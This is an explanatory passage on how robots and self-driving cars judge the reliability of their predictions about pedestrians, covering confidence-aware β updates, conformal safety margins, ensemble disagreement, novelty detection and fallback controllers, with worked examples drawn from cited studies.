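There are several options between copying a user's attitude to risk and ignoring it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma separates three positions on taking risks for someone else: defer to that person's attitude, follow a single required one, or use any reasonable one. Rethink Priorities lists seven arrangements for AI systems, from full copying to one fixed attitude for everyone. Those in between include copying within limits, a menu of fixed attitudes, and attitudes that change with the stakes.

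A car that copies its passenger's attitude to risk within limits could have a fixed cap on the risk to people outside and let the passenger ask for more caution, such as a gentler ride or a longer following distance, but not less. This would avoid most of the liability problem with Paté-Cornell's knob, since no setting would be riskier than the default.

Rethink Priorities argues that developers' own attitudes to risk deserve some weight, because developers share responsibility for what their systems do. But a developer's attitude can put other people in danger. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road at night. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and its replacement waited one second before braking hard, partly to avoid false alarms. At its speed of 39 mph, the car would cover about 17 metres in that second. Uber had accepted a greater risk of hitting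 someone in return for fewer unnecessary stops, and the pedestrian had no say in that choice.

A regulator could set the cap instead. Unlike a company, it has to answer to pedestrians as well as customers, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. It would still have to choose a number, and people who agree on all the facts could disagree about it, as the two engineers did.

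## Noticing that predictions about people are failing

A cap on risk protects people only if the predictions behind it are roughly right. Suppose a small drone is allowed to fly wherever its software estimates that the chance of hitting someone is 1% or less. The software predicts that a woman will walk straight across the room to a door. If she is heading for a window that isn't on the software's list of destinations, the drone can obey the cap and still fly into her path.

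*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone that can detect when its predictions about a person are failing. Its software compares each step the person takes with what its model predicted, and makes its later predictions less certain if the model predicted poorly.

### A person walking towards a goal

The model assumes that people usually take a short route to wherever they are going. It scores a step $u$ from position $x$ by the total distance the person would walk if they took that step and then went straight to the goal $g$:

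$$Q(x,u;g) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert.$$

Steps with better scores are more likely:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}.$$

Suppose the woman is 5 metres from the door and takes a 1-metre step in one of four directions. Her total walk to the door, including that step, is 5 metres if she steps towards it, 6.1 if she steps to either side and 7 if she steps back. The number β determines how much these differences affect the prediction.

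| β | Towards the door | To each side | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 0.002% | Almost zero |

(By this formula, standing still scores as well as a step towards the door, so a pause never counts against the model.)

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, because a person with a high β takes the shortest route and a person with a β of zero moves at random. But a woman who walks round a coffee spill is being sensible, and her path looks irrational only because the software doesn't know about the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as model confidence, which measures how well the model explains what she is doing.

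### Updating confidence after each step

The software doesn't know the right value of β, so it gives each possible value a probability $b_t(\beta)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed step:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t;\beta,g)\,b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u_t \mid x_t;\beta',g)\,b_t(\beta')}.$$

Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of β were enough, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose the woman can step towards the goal, back, left or right, or stay where she is. A trusted model gives the step towards the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the others 0.02. A distrusted model gives all five a probability of 0.2. The software starts with 90% trust in the first model, and the woman steps to the left. Trust falls to

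$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 47\%.$$

A second step to the left reduces the probability of the trusted model to about 8%. Each sideways step divides the odds on that model by 10, and each step towards the goal multiplies them by 4.6, so three steps towards the goal would bring the probability back to almost 90%.

The same arithmetic could make the software too slow to react after a long, uneventful walk. Ten steps towards the goal would raise the odds on the trusted model from 9 to 1 to about 38 million to 1, and trust would then fall below half only after eight sideways steps. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equality between observations, so that old steps count for less. If the probabilities move 2% of the way each time, trust is never above 99% at the start of a step, and two sideways steps bring it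 below half.

The software can also track several possible goals at once. If the woman turns away from the door and walks to a desk that is one of those goals, the desk becomes the more likely goal and β can stay high. If her path fits none of the goals, β falls.

### How lower confidence changes the flight path

The software predicts where the woman will be by averaging the predictions for the different values of β, weighted by their probabilities. She can reach the spot two steps to her left in two steps only by going left twice. With 90% trust, the chance that she does is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.44%. After one surprising step, when trust is 47%, it is 2.1%. With a 1% limit, the drone may plan to be at that spot in the first case but not in the second.

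A real drone also strays from its planned path because of wind and its own momentum. The planner uses a tracking method called FaSTrack, which calculates in advance how far the drone can stray under the worst conditions it allows for. For each planned position, the planner then adds up the probability that the woman will be anywhere she could touch a drone that has strayed up to that distance, and it rejects the position if the total exceeds 1%.

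The limit is supposed to apply to the whole flight, but the planner uses the highest risk at any one moment as its estimate of the total. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the true total could be anywhere from 1% to nearly 10%, depending on whether the same movements by the woman would cause a collision at each moment. Fisac and colleagues accept that their estimate tends to be too low, but they expect frequent replanning to compensate, since the drone can change course when the risk rises. Replanning only helps if the drone has time to get out of the way, and in their example the drone flies at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction while the person walks at 1 m/s.

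### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed the walks in a simulation with a drone that had to cross the same space, and compared the adaptive method with two fixed values of β. With β at 0.05, the drone barely relied on the model, and with β at 10, it relied on the model almost completely.

| Setting | Distance from the person | Drone's travel time |
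|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Person walks round a spill that the software doesn't know about | Adaptive drone kept further away than either fixed one | Adaptive drone was faster than both |
| Person visits two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Adaptive drone was several seconds faster than both |

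Surprisingly, the distrustful drone came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive one did. This may be because a vaguer prediction can lower the calculated risk at any one spot, as in the earlier example of a boy in a car's path. If the woman were equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square test area, the chance of her being in any given 30-centimetre square would be 0.7%. That is below the limit, so a drone that knew nothing about where she was could fly anywhere. The allowance for tracking error makes the square larger, which raises the chance, but in a big enough room it would fall below the limit again.

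The two fixed settings are also extremes. A fixed β of 1 might have done better than either, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage the adaptive method would keep against that setting. The replayed walkers couldn't react to the drone, although the researchers also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

### Confidence in learned predictors

Drivers follow lanes and stop at signs, so a shortest-route model predicts them badly. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the same idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration from the road layout and the surrounding traffic. The network gives a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the spread around the mean, and β widens the spread:

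$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\ \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\big).$$

A β of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, while a β of 0.03, the lowest value used, makes its standard deviation about 5.8 times as large. The software calculates where the other car could reach in the next 3 seconds and brakes if its own car's path crosses that area.

They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes. In one, a driver begins a U-turn from the far right lane while an automated car approaches at 21 m/s (47 mph). The network predicted that the other car would stay still or creep forward. With the confidence update, the automated car detected the conflict 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time, braking at 4.2 m/s². Without the update, it detected the conflict only 10 metres before the line. Even braking at 10 m/s², it needed 22 metres to stop, so it entered the junction and collided with the other car.

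In the second scene, a car went through a stop sign while the cars around it waited. Because those cars were waiting, the network predicted that it would wait too. With the update, the automated car detected the conflict 48 metres before the line instead of 6, and stopped instead of crashing.

These two successes are weak evidence. Nakamura and Bansal looked for unusual manoeuvres that the network would probably get wrong, and adjusted the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both cases without being too cautious. They didn't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

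The area that the car avoids also doesn't cover everything the other driver might do. The software considers only the middle of the predicted range for steering and for acceleration, which holds 7.5% of the probability for each. At the lowest β, each range is 5.8 times as wide, but the original prediction still gives it only about a 41% chance of containing what the driver does. The calculation partly makes up for this by assuming the other driver could hold the most extreme action in the range for all 3 seconds, but a sudden hard swerve could still fall outside the area.

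The lowest β also affects how quickly trust returns. When a person acts exactly as predicted, the odds in favor of the network are multiplied by about 33 if the lowest β is 0.03, but only by 10 if it is 0.1. This would explain why Nakamura and Bansal found that trust took longer to return at higher settings.

### Several people at once

The number of ways that people can affect one another grows quickly with the size of the group. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, leave these effects out and keep a separate β for each person. If two people swerve to avoid each other, both models do badly and both predictions should widen, though the researchers offer this as a hypothesis. Their planner combines the risks as if the people moved independently:

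$$P(\text{collision}) \approx 1 - \prod_i (1 - P_i).$$

Two people who each pose a 0.6% risk together pose a 1.2% risk, which would be over a 1% limit. A demonstration of the system used two drones and two people.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation fast enough for larger groups by following 8,192 imagined versions of each person in parallel on a graphics processor. A prediction for one person takes 8 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a simple version on an ordinary processor. A wheeled robot used this method to move among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room.

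At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that anyone the camera detected as standing still would not move fast. That may be reasonable for adults in a laboratory, but on a street it would rule out the possibility that a child standing at the kerb is about to run.

Their way of combining the risks from several people is also more lenient than Bajcsy and colleagues'. It takes the highest risk from any one person, and the planner treats a position as blocked only if that risk is at least 10%. If two people each have a 9% chance of being in the robot's way, the planner uses 9% and lets the robot through, although the chance of meeting at least one of them is about 17% if they move independently.

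Lu and colleagues observed some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people moving differently than the model assumed. They don't report how many and didn't run another method for comparison. The experiment shows that the predictions are fast enough to use but not how safe they make the robot.

### Surprise as a measurement

The β update is closely related to surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected an event is, defined as $-\log P(x)$ for an event $x$. With natural logarithms, a sideways step in the five-step example has a surprisal of 3.9 under the trusted model and 1.6 under the distrusted one. The difference is 2.3, the logarithm of 10, so the step divides the odds on the trusted model by 10. Trust therefore falls whenever a step is more surprising under the trusted model than under the distrusted one.

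*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used a learned predictor to calculate surprise in real traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. It studied two events, a car cutting in suddenly and a car braking abruptly in the middle of a turn. One established measure, Bayesian surprise, is the size of the change in belief that an observation causes. Its drawback is that it also counts good news. In the five-step example, a step towards the goal raises trust from 90% to about 98%, which is a change in belief but no cause for alarm. The paper's own measure, Antithesis, counts only a rise in the likelihood of something previously unexpected.

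Antithesis peaked in both events, but comparing the current prediction with a very recent one gave lower peaks, because the two predictions had had less time to diverge. A monitor that compares predictions made only a moment apart therefore gets a weaker signal.

### Why the alarm comes late

β can fall only after someone has done something unexpected, so the first surprising movement always happens while the old prediction is in force. This matters little if a woman drifts off course several metres from a slow drone. But a child who runs out from a metre away can reach a car's path before the brakes take hold, even if confidence in the model collapses instantly. The extra room has to be there before she moves.

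With a learned predictor, designers may not be able to rely on its own stated uncertainty. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that such predictors can fail silently: the predicted paths still look plausible and the stated uncertainty doesn't rise, but the predictions are wrong. Their monitor ignores the stated uncertainty and tracks the actual errors. It compares each block of recent errors with the normal pattern and keeps a running total:

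$$W_k = \max\{0,\ W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}.$$

$D_k$ is how far the latest errors differ from normal, and $\zeta$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $W_k$ passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver also lets surprise build up before it replans completely. Until then, it only adds one action at a time to its existing plan.

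In one comparison, Guo and Su's monitor took an average of 17.5 time steps to detect a change, compared with 26.9 for the method from *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). If a step lasts a tenth of a second, 17.5 steps is 1.75 seconds, in which a car at 20 mph travels about 16 metres. Scoring the predictions adds a further delay, because a prediction of the next 3 seconds can't be fully scored until those 3 seconds have passed.

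When set to catch 95% of failures, the monitor also raises false alarms in 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in dense city traffic. Places with many pedestrians were among the hardest, because prediction errors there jump between low and high at almost every time step even when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su created all these failures artificially by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors.

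Some planners replace β with a set of actions that each driver might take, but the first surprise is a problem for them too. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a guessed set of accelerations that a nearby driver might use, and enlarges it whenever the driver does something outside it. If the initial set is narrow and the driver has never braked hard, the first hard braking falls outside it. A designer can avoid this by including the worst case from the start, but updates never remove anything from the set, so the planner would then have to allow for the worst case throughout. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) lets its predictions shrink again once it has confirmed the driver's new behaviour.

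### A wrong model without a reason

A low β shows that the model fits badly, but not why. The woman in the room may be avoiding a spill, looking for her keys or stepping aside to let the robot pass. The software widens its predictions in all three cases, but the robot should probably keep back in the first two and go ahead in the third.

People often step aside for robots, but Fisac and colleagues' model assumes that they never react. *AToM* (2025) studied people who met a robot repeatedly at a doorway. Trajectron++ and a simple constant-speed model both failed to predict people who left their straight path to give way. The participants also got better at predicting the robot over time, so a model that fitted their first meeting might not fit a later one.

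Designers can add possible reasons for failed predictions to the model. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, infer how the person and the robot influence each other and how closely the person follows the model. With real traffic data, their safety monitor was less restrictive than traditional ones. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) gives β a narrower meaning. It is 1 if the person is concerned about the robot and 0 if not, and the robot updates the probability of each after every action. This could help a robot decide whether to wait for someone who is looking at their phone. But the software can only choose between the reasons its designers listed.

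A bad prediction may not matter to the robot. If a jogger on the pavement unexpectedly turns away from the road, the model was wrong but the car has no reason to slow down. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) therefore ranks prediction failures by regret, which is how much worse the robot's decision was than the best one available. In one example, a robot car predicts that a stopped truck will drive off, changes lane and crashes. This failure scores 0.56, compared with 0.34 for a case where the car swerves too aggressively to avoid nearby traffic. The score helps engineers find the failures worth fixing, but they can only calculate it afterwards.

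A planner that becomes less cautious once it is confident in its model of a person is vulnerable if that model is wrong. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a car whose software must work out whether a person crossing the road is on foot, moving at up to 2 m/s, or on a Segway, moving at up to 8 m/s. The software stops guarding against either possibility once the estimated probability of that possibility falls below 20%. If it wrongly rules out the Segway, the car may leave the person far too little room.

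Hu also trained a simulated opponent to cause collisions. The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the two possibilities about equally likely, so the car couldn't tell them apart in time. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may reveal just as little about what they will do, without meaning to. Hu's solution is to check and use the safety system only where the car is likely to understand the person correctly. The check uses conformal prediction, which estimates error rates from sample cases.

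All of these methods depend on observing people. While a child is hidden behind a van, the software can't compare her movements with its predictions, so nothing she does can lower its confidence in them. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a car that began with no belief in a hidden pedestrian collided in every run where one suddenly appeared.

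## Keeping error estimates accurate and recognising unfamiliar conditions

A fall in β shows that one person isn't moving as the model predicted, but it takes many predictions to tell whether the model's probabilities are right in general.

### Stated and observed frequencies

A predictor has good calibration if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Of all the pedestrians to whom it gives a 10% chance of stepping into the road, about 10% should do so. Suppose a company checks 11,300 predictions about people standing at a kerb:

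| Stated chance of stepping out | Number of predictions | People who stepped out | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

This predictor is overconfident because its low probabilities are too low and its high ones too high. Cooke and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident when their probabilities come from a single pass through one network.

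Changing the risk metric doesn't correct for an overconfident predictor. Suppose the predictor gives a collision a 1% chance when the true figure is 3%, and the harm score is 225. A chance constraint of 1% lets the car go ahead at three times the permitted risk. The expected harm is calculated as 2.25 instead of 6.75, and CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes as 45 instead of 135. A worst-case planner ignores probabilities, so this error doesn't affect it as long as the collision is among the futures it considers. But if the software drops futures that look very unlikely, an overconfident predictor will make it drop some real dangers.

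The company could correct the predictor by replacing each stated probability with the recorded frequency, so that 1% becomes 3%. (A distributionally robust planner would instead allow for a range of errors.) The correction works only while people keep behaving as they did in the record.

Good calibration also doesn't make a predictor useful. In this record, 655 of the 11,300 people stepped out, so a predictor that gave everyone a 5.8% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same figure to a child chasing a ball and a man reading a newspaper.

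### A safety margin from past errors

Many predictors give only a position, with no probability attached. Conformal prediction turns the past errors of such a predictor into a safety margin, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, set out the method, which has four steps:

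1. Collect $n$ past errors. Each is the distance between where the predictor placed a person and where that person actually was. These people must not be in the data that trained the predictor, or the errors will be too small.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$ and calculate $q = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
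4. Use the $q$th smallest error as the margin $C$, and keep at least that far from the next predicted position.

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where people will be one second later, and its last twenty errors, in centimetres, were 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 31, 34, 36, 40, 43, 47, 52, 58, 65, 74, 90 and 140. For a miss rate of 10%, the rank $q$ is (20 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th smallest error is 90, so the margin is 90 centimetres, plus room for the person's body.

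For a miss rate of 5%, $q$ is 20 and the margin is 140 centimetres. For 1%, $q$ is 21, but there are only 20 errors, so the method gives an infinite margin. A finite margin requires at least 99 past errors for a 1% miss rate and at least 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

The guarantee is that the next error $R_{n+1}$ satisfies

$$P(R_{n+1} \le C) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

provided that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The proof takes only a few lines. If the order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 21. It is within the margin if it ranks 19th or lower, and the chance of that is 19/21, or 90.5%.

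That 90.5% is an average over all the batches of twenty errors that the robot might have collected. If the errors are independent, about 39% of batches give a margin that covers less than 90% of later errors, and 7% give one that covers less than 80%. Coverage varies less between larger batches.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If one person in ten is a child, a margin that covers 95% of errors for adults and only 45% for children still covers 90% overall. A designer who wants 90% coverage for children has to collect errors for children separately. Like VaR, the margin also does not reflect how far errors exceed it. Increasing the largest error from 140 centimetres to 5 metres would not change the 90-centimetre margin.

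### When past errors stop being a guide

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose it starts to rain, people begin to run, and every error doubles. Seven of the twenty errors, or 35%, would then exceed the 90-centimetre margin. Cooke and colleagues give more drastic examples, such as a predictor trained on orderly American streets and then used among the scooters of Vietnam.

The robot can also change the conditions itself. Dixit and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may stop when a robot comes too close. Errors collected while the robot kept 3 metres away from people don't show how people will move when it passes at 90 centimetres. A smaller margin lets the robot pass closer, so a margin based on those errors can become wrong once the robot uses it.

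A child at the kerb who will either stay put or run poses the same difficulty for conformal prediction as for a single bell curve. According to Cooke and colleagues, planners have so far used conformal prediction only with predictors that give one likely path. If that path has the child staying put, the margin around it will miss her when she runs unless it is wide enough to cover both possibilities.

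### Widening the margin after a miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It replaces the fixed miss rate with a working rate $\delta_t$ that changes after every prediction:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error was outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the rate adapts. The software then uses $\delta_{t+1}$ to recalculate the margin from the past errors. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the margin.

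With a target $\delta$ of 10% and a $\gamma$ of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.5. One miss takes the delivery robot's rate from 10% to 5.5% and its margin from 90 to 140 centimetres, ignoring the new error that would join the list. Nine successes in a row bring the margin back to 90. A second miss straight after the first would lower the rate to 1%, making the margin calculated from twenty errors infinite. Dixit and colleagues cap the margin at the largest physically possible error, since there is a limit to how fast a person or object can accelerate.

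The rule comes with a guarantee that doesn't need exchangeability. Over $T$ predictions, the share of misses is at most

$$\delta + \frac{\delta_0 + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the starting rate. With the robot's settings this is 10% plus $3/T$, so at most 13% over 100 predictions and 25% over 20. With a $\gamma$ of 0.005, the limit over 100 predictions would be 31%. A higher $\gamma$ makes the guarantee useful sooner, but the margin jumps around more.

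This holds for any sequence of errors, including errors in predicting a pedestrian who reacts to the robot, but it covers only the average over time. A margin that was infinite for nine predictions out of ten and zero for the tenth would satisfy it. More realistically, a woman walking along a pavement may be easy to predict until she turns towards the road, so the misses may come just when the margin matters. The margin widens only after the first miss, the same delay that affects β.

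### Dodging a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues' planner uses a separate margin for each step ahead, because predictions get worse further into the future. A drone that must stay half a metre from an obstacle has to stay half a metre plus that step's margin from each predicted position. The margins for later steps are based on older predictions, because a prediction can't be scored until the time it refers to has arrived.

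They simulated a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. The results for a target miss rate of 2.5% were:

| Method | Runs in which the planner kept finding a permitted path | Avoided the frisbee in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal margins | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| Earlier distributionally robust method | 87.4% | 100% |
| Filter that assumes bell-shaped errors | 97.1% | 100% |

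Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone avoided the frisbee without keeping needlessly far away. Its closest distance to the frisbee was, on average, about half that of the drone with the bell-curve filter. But their planner found no permitted path at some point in about one run in six, compared with one in 34 for the filter, so I don't think the adaptive margins performed better overall. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the margin when $\gamma$ is too high, and suggest adding a backup controller.

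The formal guarantee covers only predictions one step ahead. The drone replanned 20 times a second, so one step was a twentieth of a second. The guarantee also assumes that the planner always finds a permitted path.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds conformal margins into a shield around a planner for moving among pedestrians, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planning methods that use them. Like β, these margins don't adjust for pedestrians the sensors haven't detected.

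### Networks that disagree

Detectors and predictors are most likely to fail on scenes unlike those in their training data. Shakarian and Wei (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification's Role in Metacognition* that it is often impossible to collect data covering everything a driving system might encounter. The machine therefore needs to recognise unfamiliar input while it is moving.

A machine can recognise unfamiliar conditions by comparing the predictions of several neural networks. In a method called bootstrapping, each network is trained on a different random sample of the same recordings. Their predictions should be similar where there are many similar recordings and differ where there are few. Another method, called dropout, takes less computation. It runs one network many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and compares the results.

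Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, combined the two methods to make robots slow down when unsure. Each network looks at a camera image and a planned movement, and produces a score $f$ for how likely a collision is. The planner uses

$$\tilde P = L\big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\big), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}},$$

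so disagreement raises the estimated probability of a collision. It then multiplies this estimate by the square of the robot's speed to get the cost of a collision.

Suppose the networks' average score is −3 and $\lambda$ is 2. If the networks agree completely, the estimated chance of a collision is 4.7%. It rises to 12% if their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 73% if the standard deviation is 2. Suppose the planner also penalises the square of any shortfall from a target speed of 1.6 m/s, and gives the collision cost four times as much weight as this penalty. The best speeds in the three cases are then 1.3 m/s, 1.1 m/s and 0.4 m/s.

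The formula adds the disagreement before converting scores to probabilities because the conversion can make a large disagreement almost disappear. For example, scores of −10 and −5 are far apart, but they convert to probabilities of 0.005% and 0.7%.

Kahn and colleagues tested this on a small drone and a model car that were learning to avoid obstacles. The drone crashed much less often than one that ignored disagreement, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but that figure is weak evidence because it comes from only two training runs per setting. In a more informative simulation, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Small constants made the drone no safer, and a large one made it safer only by slowing it down everywhere.

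They also warn that the robot can crash badly if its networks agree too readily, and will always be too slow if they disagree too readily. Networks trained on similar recordings may all make the same mistake in a new place. In a 2024 test of a robot moving near a person, *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that a group of networks had the opposite problem. They reported high epistemic uncertainty all the time, so the reading couldn't show when something was new.

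### Novelty scores

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, also doubted that bootstrapping and dropout would work on very unfamiliar images. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images rebuilds those well and others badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a novelty score. When an image was new, their robot switched from its neural network to a simpler, safe behaviour. In familiar surroundings, it travelled 50% faster than a robot that always used the simpler behaviour.

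Many later scores are based on unusual patterns inside the detector. Their main practical problem is that new things are often harmless. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows two older scores marking tree trunks in a forest as unfamiliar objects. A car that braked for every trunk would be useless on a country road. The paper's own method picks out objects such as armchairs and fallen branches with fewer false alarms.

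A familiar scene can also be dangerous. If a detector often misses people who are partly hidden in crowds, a crowded street will get a low novelty score even when the detector has missed someone. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict the failure itself. They used about 58,000 everyday photographs, labelling each one unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it and safe otherwise.

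They then set each method to reject 5% of safe images and measured what share of people the detector had found in the remaining images.

| Monitor | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Three novelty scores | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| No monitor | 64.3% | Not compared here |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty scores barely helped, while the trained monitor cut the share of missed people from 36% to 16%, though the 16% excludes people in images the monitor rejected. In bad weather, the monitor's lead over the novelty scores shrank from 19 percentage points to about 3, and the detector still missed 29% of the people in images the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary photographs and did not change it for bad weather, so the false-alarm rate in fog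 may not be 5%.

### How often a false alarm is acceptable

A false-alarm rate of 5% per image is also far too high for a car to act on every alarm. At ten images a second, the car would get one false alarm every 2 seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in bursts, because consecutive images look alike, but braking at each burst would still be dangerous.

Monitors that add up evidence over time can do better. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) measures false alarms by the average time between them when nothing is wrong. At ten checks a second, one false alarm an hour is one in 36,000 checks. In the standard theory of these monitors, the detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Reducing false alarms from one every 100 seconds to one an hour therefore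 increases the delay by about 50%.

Guo and Su also found that normal prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group. The high group made up between 6% and 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and the traffic data. A single threshold would either raise frequent false alarms in city centres or miss problems on motorways. The number of road users and their speeds didn't reliably indicate which group applied, so the monitor infers it from the latest error and adjusts its threshold. But a large error could come from an ordinary busy street or an unfamiliar one, and the two are hard to distinguish from errors alone.

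### Slowing down or switching controllers

Kahn and colleagues' robots slow down by degrees, while Richter and Roy's changes to another controller. Both approaches have something to recommend them.

With a graded speed limit, false alarms do little harm because a slightly worrying reading slows the machine only a little. Subtracting a conformal margin from the clear distance can produce such a limit directly. With 10 metres of clear road and a half-second reaction time, the stopping formula allowed about 20 mph. A 90-centimetre margin lowers the limit to 19 mph, and a 3-metre margin lowers it to 16 mph.

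Slowing down doesn't help if the planner keeps steering towards something it has misinterpreted. Switching to a simpler controller is then better, as long as that controller works in the unfamiliar place. Kahn and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method doesn't need an engineer to design such a controller. A false alarm also does more harm when the car switches controllers than when it slows down, because it loses all the benefit of its main planner at once.

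A novelty score that hovers around the threshold could make the car switch back and forth between controllers. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds. For example, the car could switch to the simpler controller when the score rises above 0.8 and return only when it falls below 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator or bringing the car to a safe stop as further responses.

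### A monitor with its own source of information

Suppose a detector misses one child in 100, and its monitor catches 90% of those misses. One child in 1,000 then goes unnoticed. But if half of the misses come from low sun shining into a camera that the monitor also uses, the monitor may catch none of that half. The figure would then rise to 5.5 in 1,000, with most of the remaining risk coming from this shared failure.

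Zimmermann and colleagues object to monitors that rely only on signals from inside the detector, because those signals can look normal even when the detector misses a person. Their monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a separate network trained on a large collection of images. It converts each set of signals into a vector of 64 numbers and measures how closely the directions of the two vectors match. A perfect match scores 1, and the monitor accepts an image only if its score is above 0.843.

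This comparison is useful even when an image is so strange that both networks produce meaningless signals. The two sets of numbers should then be unrelated, so the score would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, and the monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm.

The comparison with novelty scores doesn't prove that the outside network explains the difference in performance, because the monitor also learned from labelled examples of the detector's misses and the novelty scores did not. Zimmermann and colleagues do report that adding DINO worked better than using the detector's signals alone. But both networks receive the same photograph, so neither can detect a child hidden behind a van.

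A separate sensor gives more protection. Lidar can detect a solid object in the road even if no network recognises it as a child. The fallback also needs to be independent of the pedestrian detector. A simpler controller that brakes for detected pedestrians won't brake for one the detector missed, but a lower speed limit helps in either case.

### A vehicle that assesses its own judgement

Cooke and colleagues suggest building these methods into a form of metacognition, a term psychologists use for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. In a car it would have three parts:

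- Monitoring: the car estimates how reliable its own predictions are, for example with conformal margins or by recognising unfamiliar scenes.
- Control: it slows down, gathers information or changes its risk metric to suit. It could use CVaR in an unfamiliar street and average cost in a familiar one.
- Communication: it shows other people how sure it is, for example by starting to slow early when it intends to give way.

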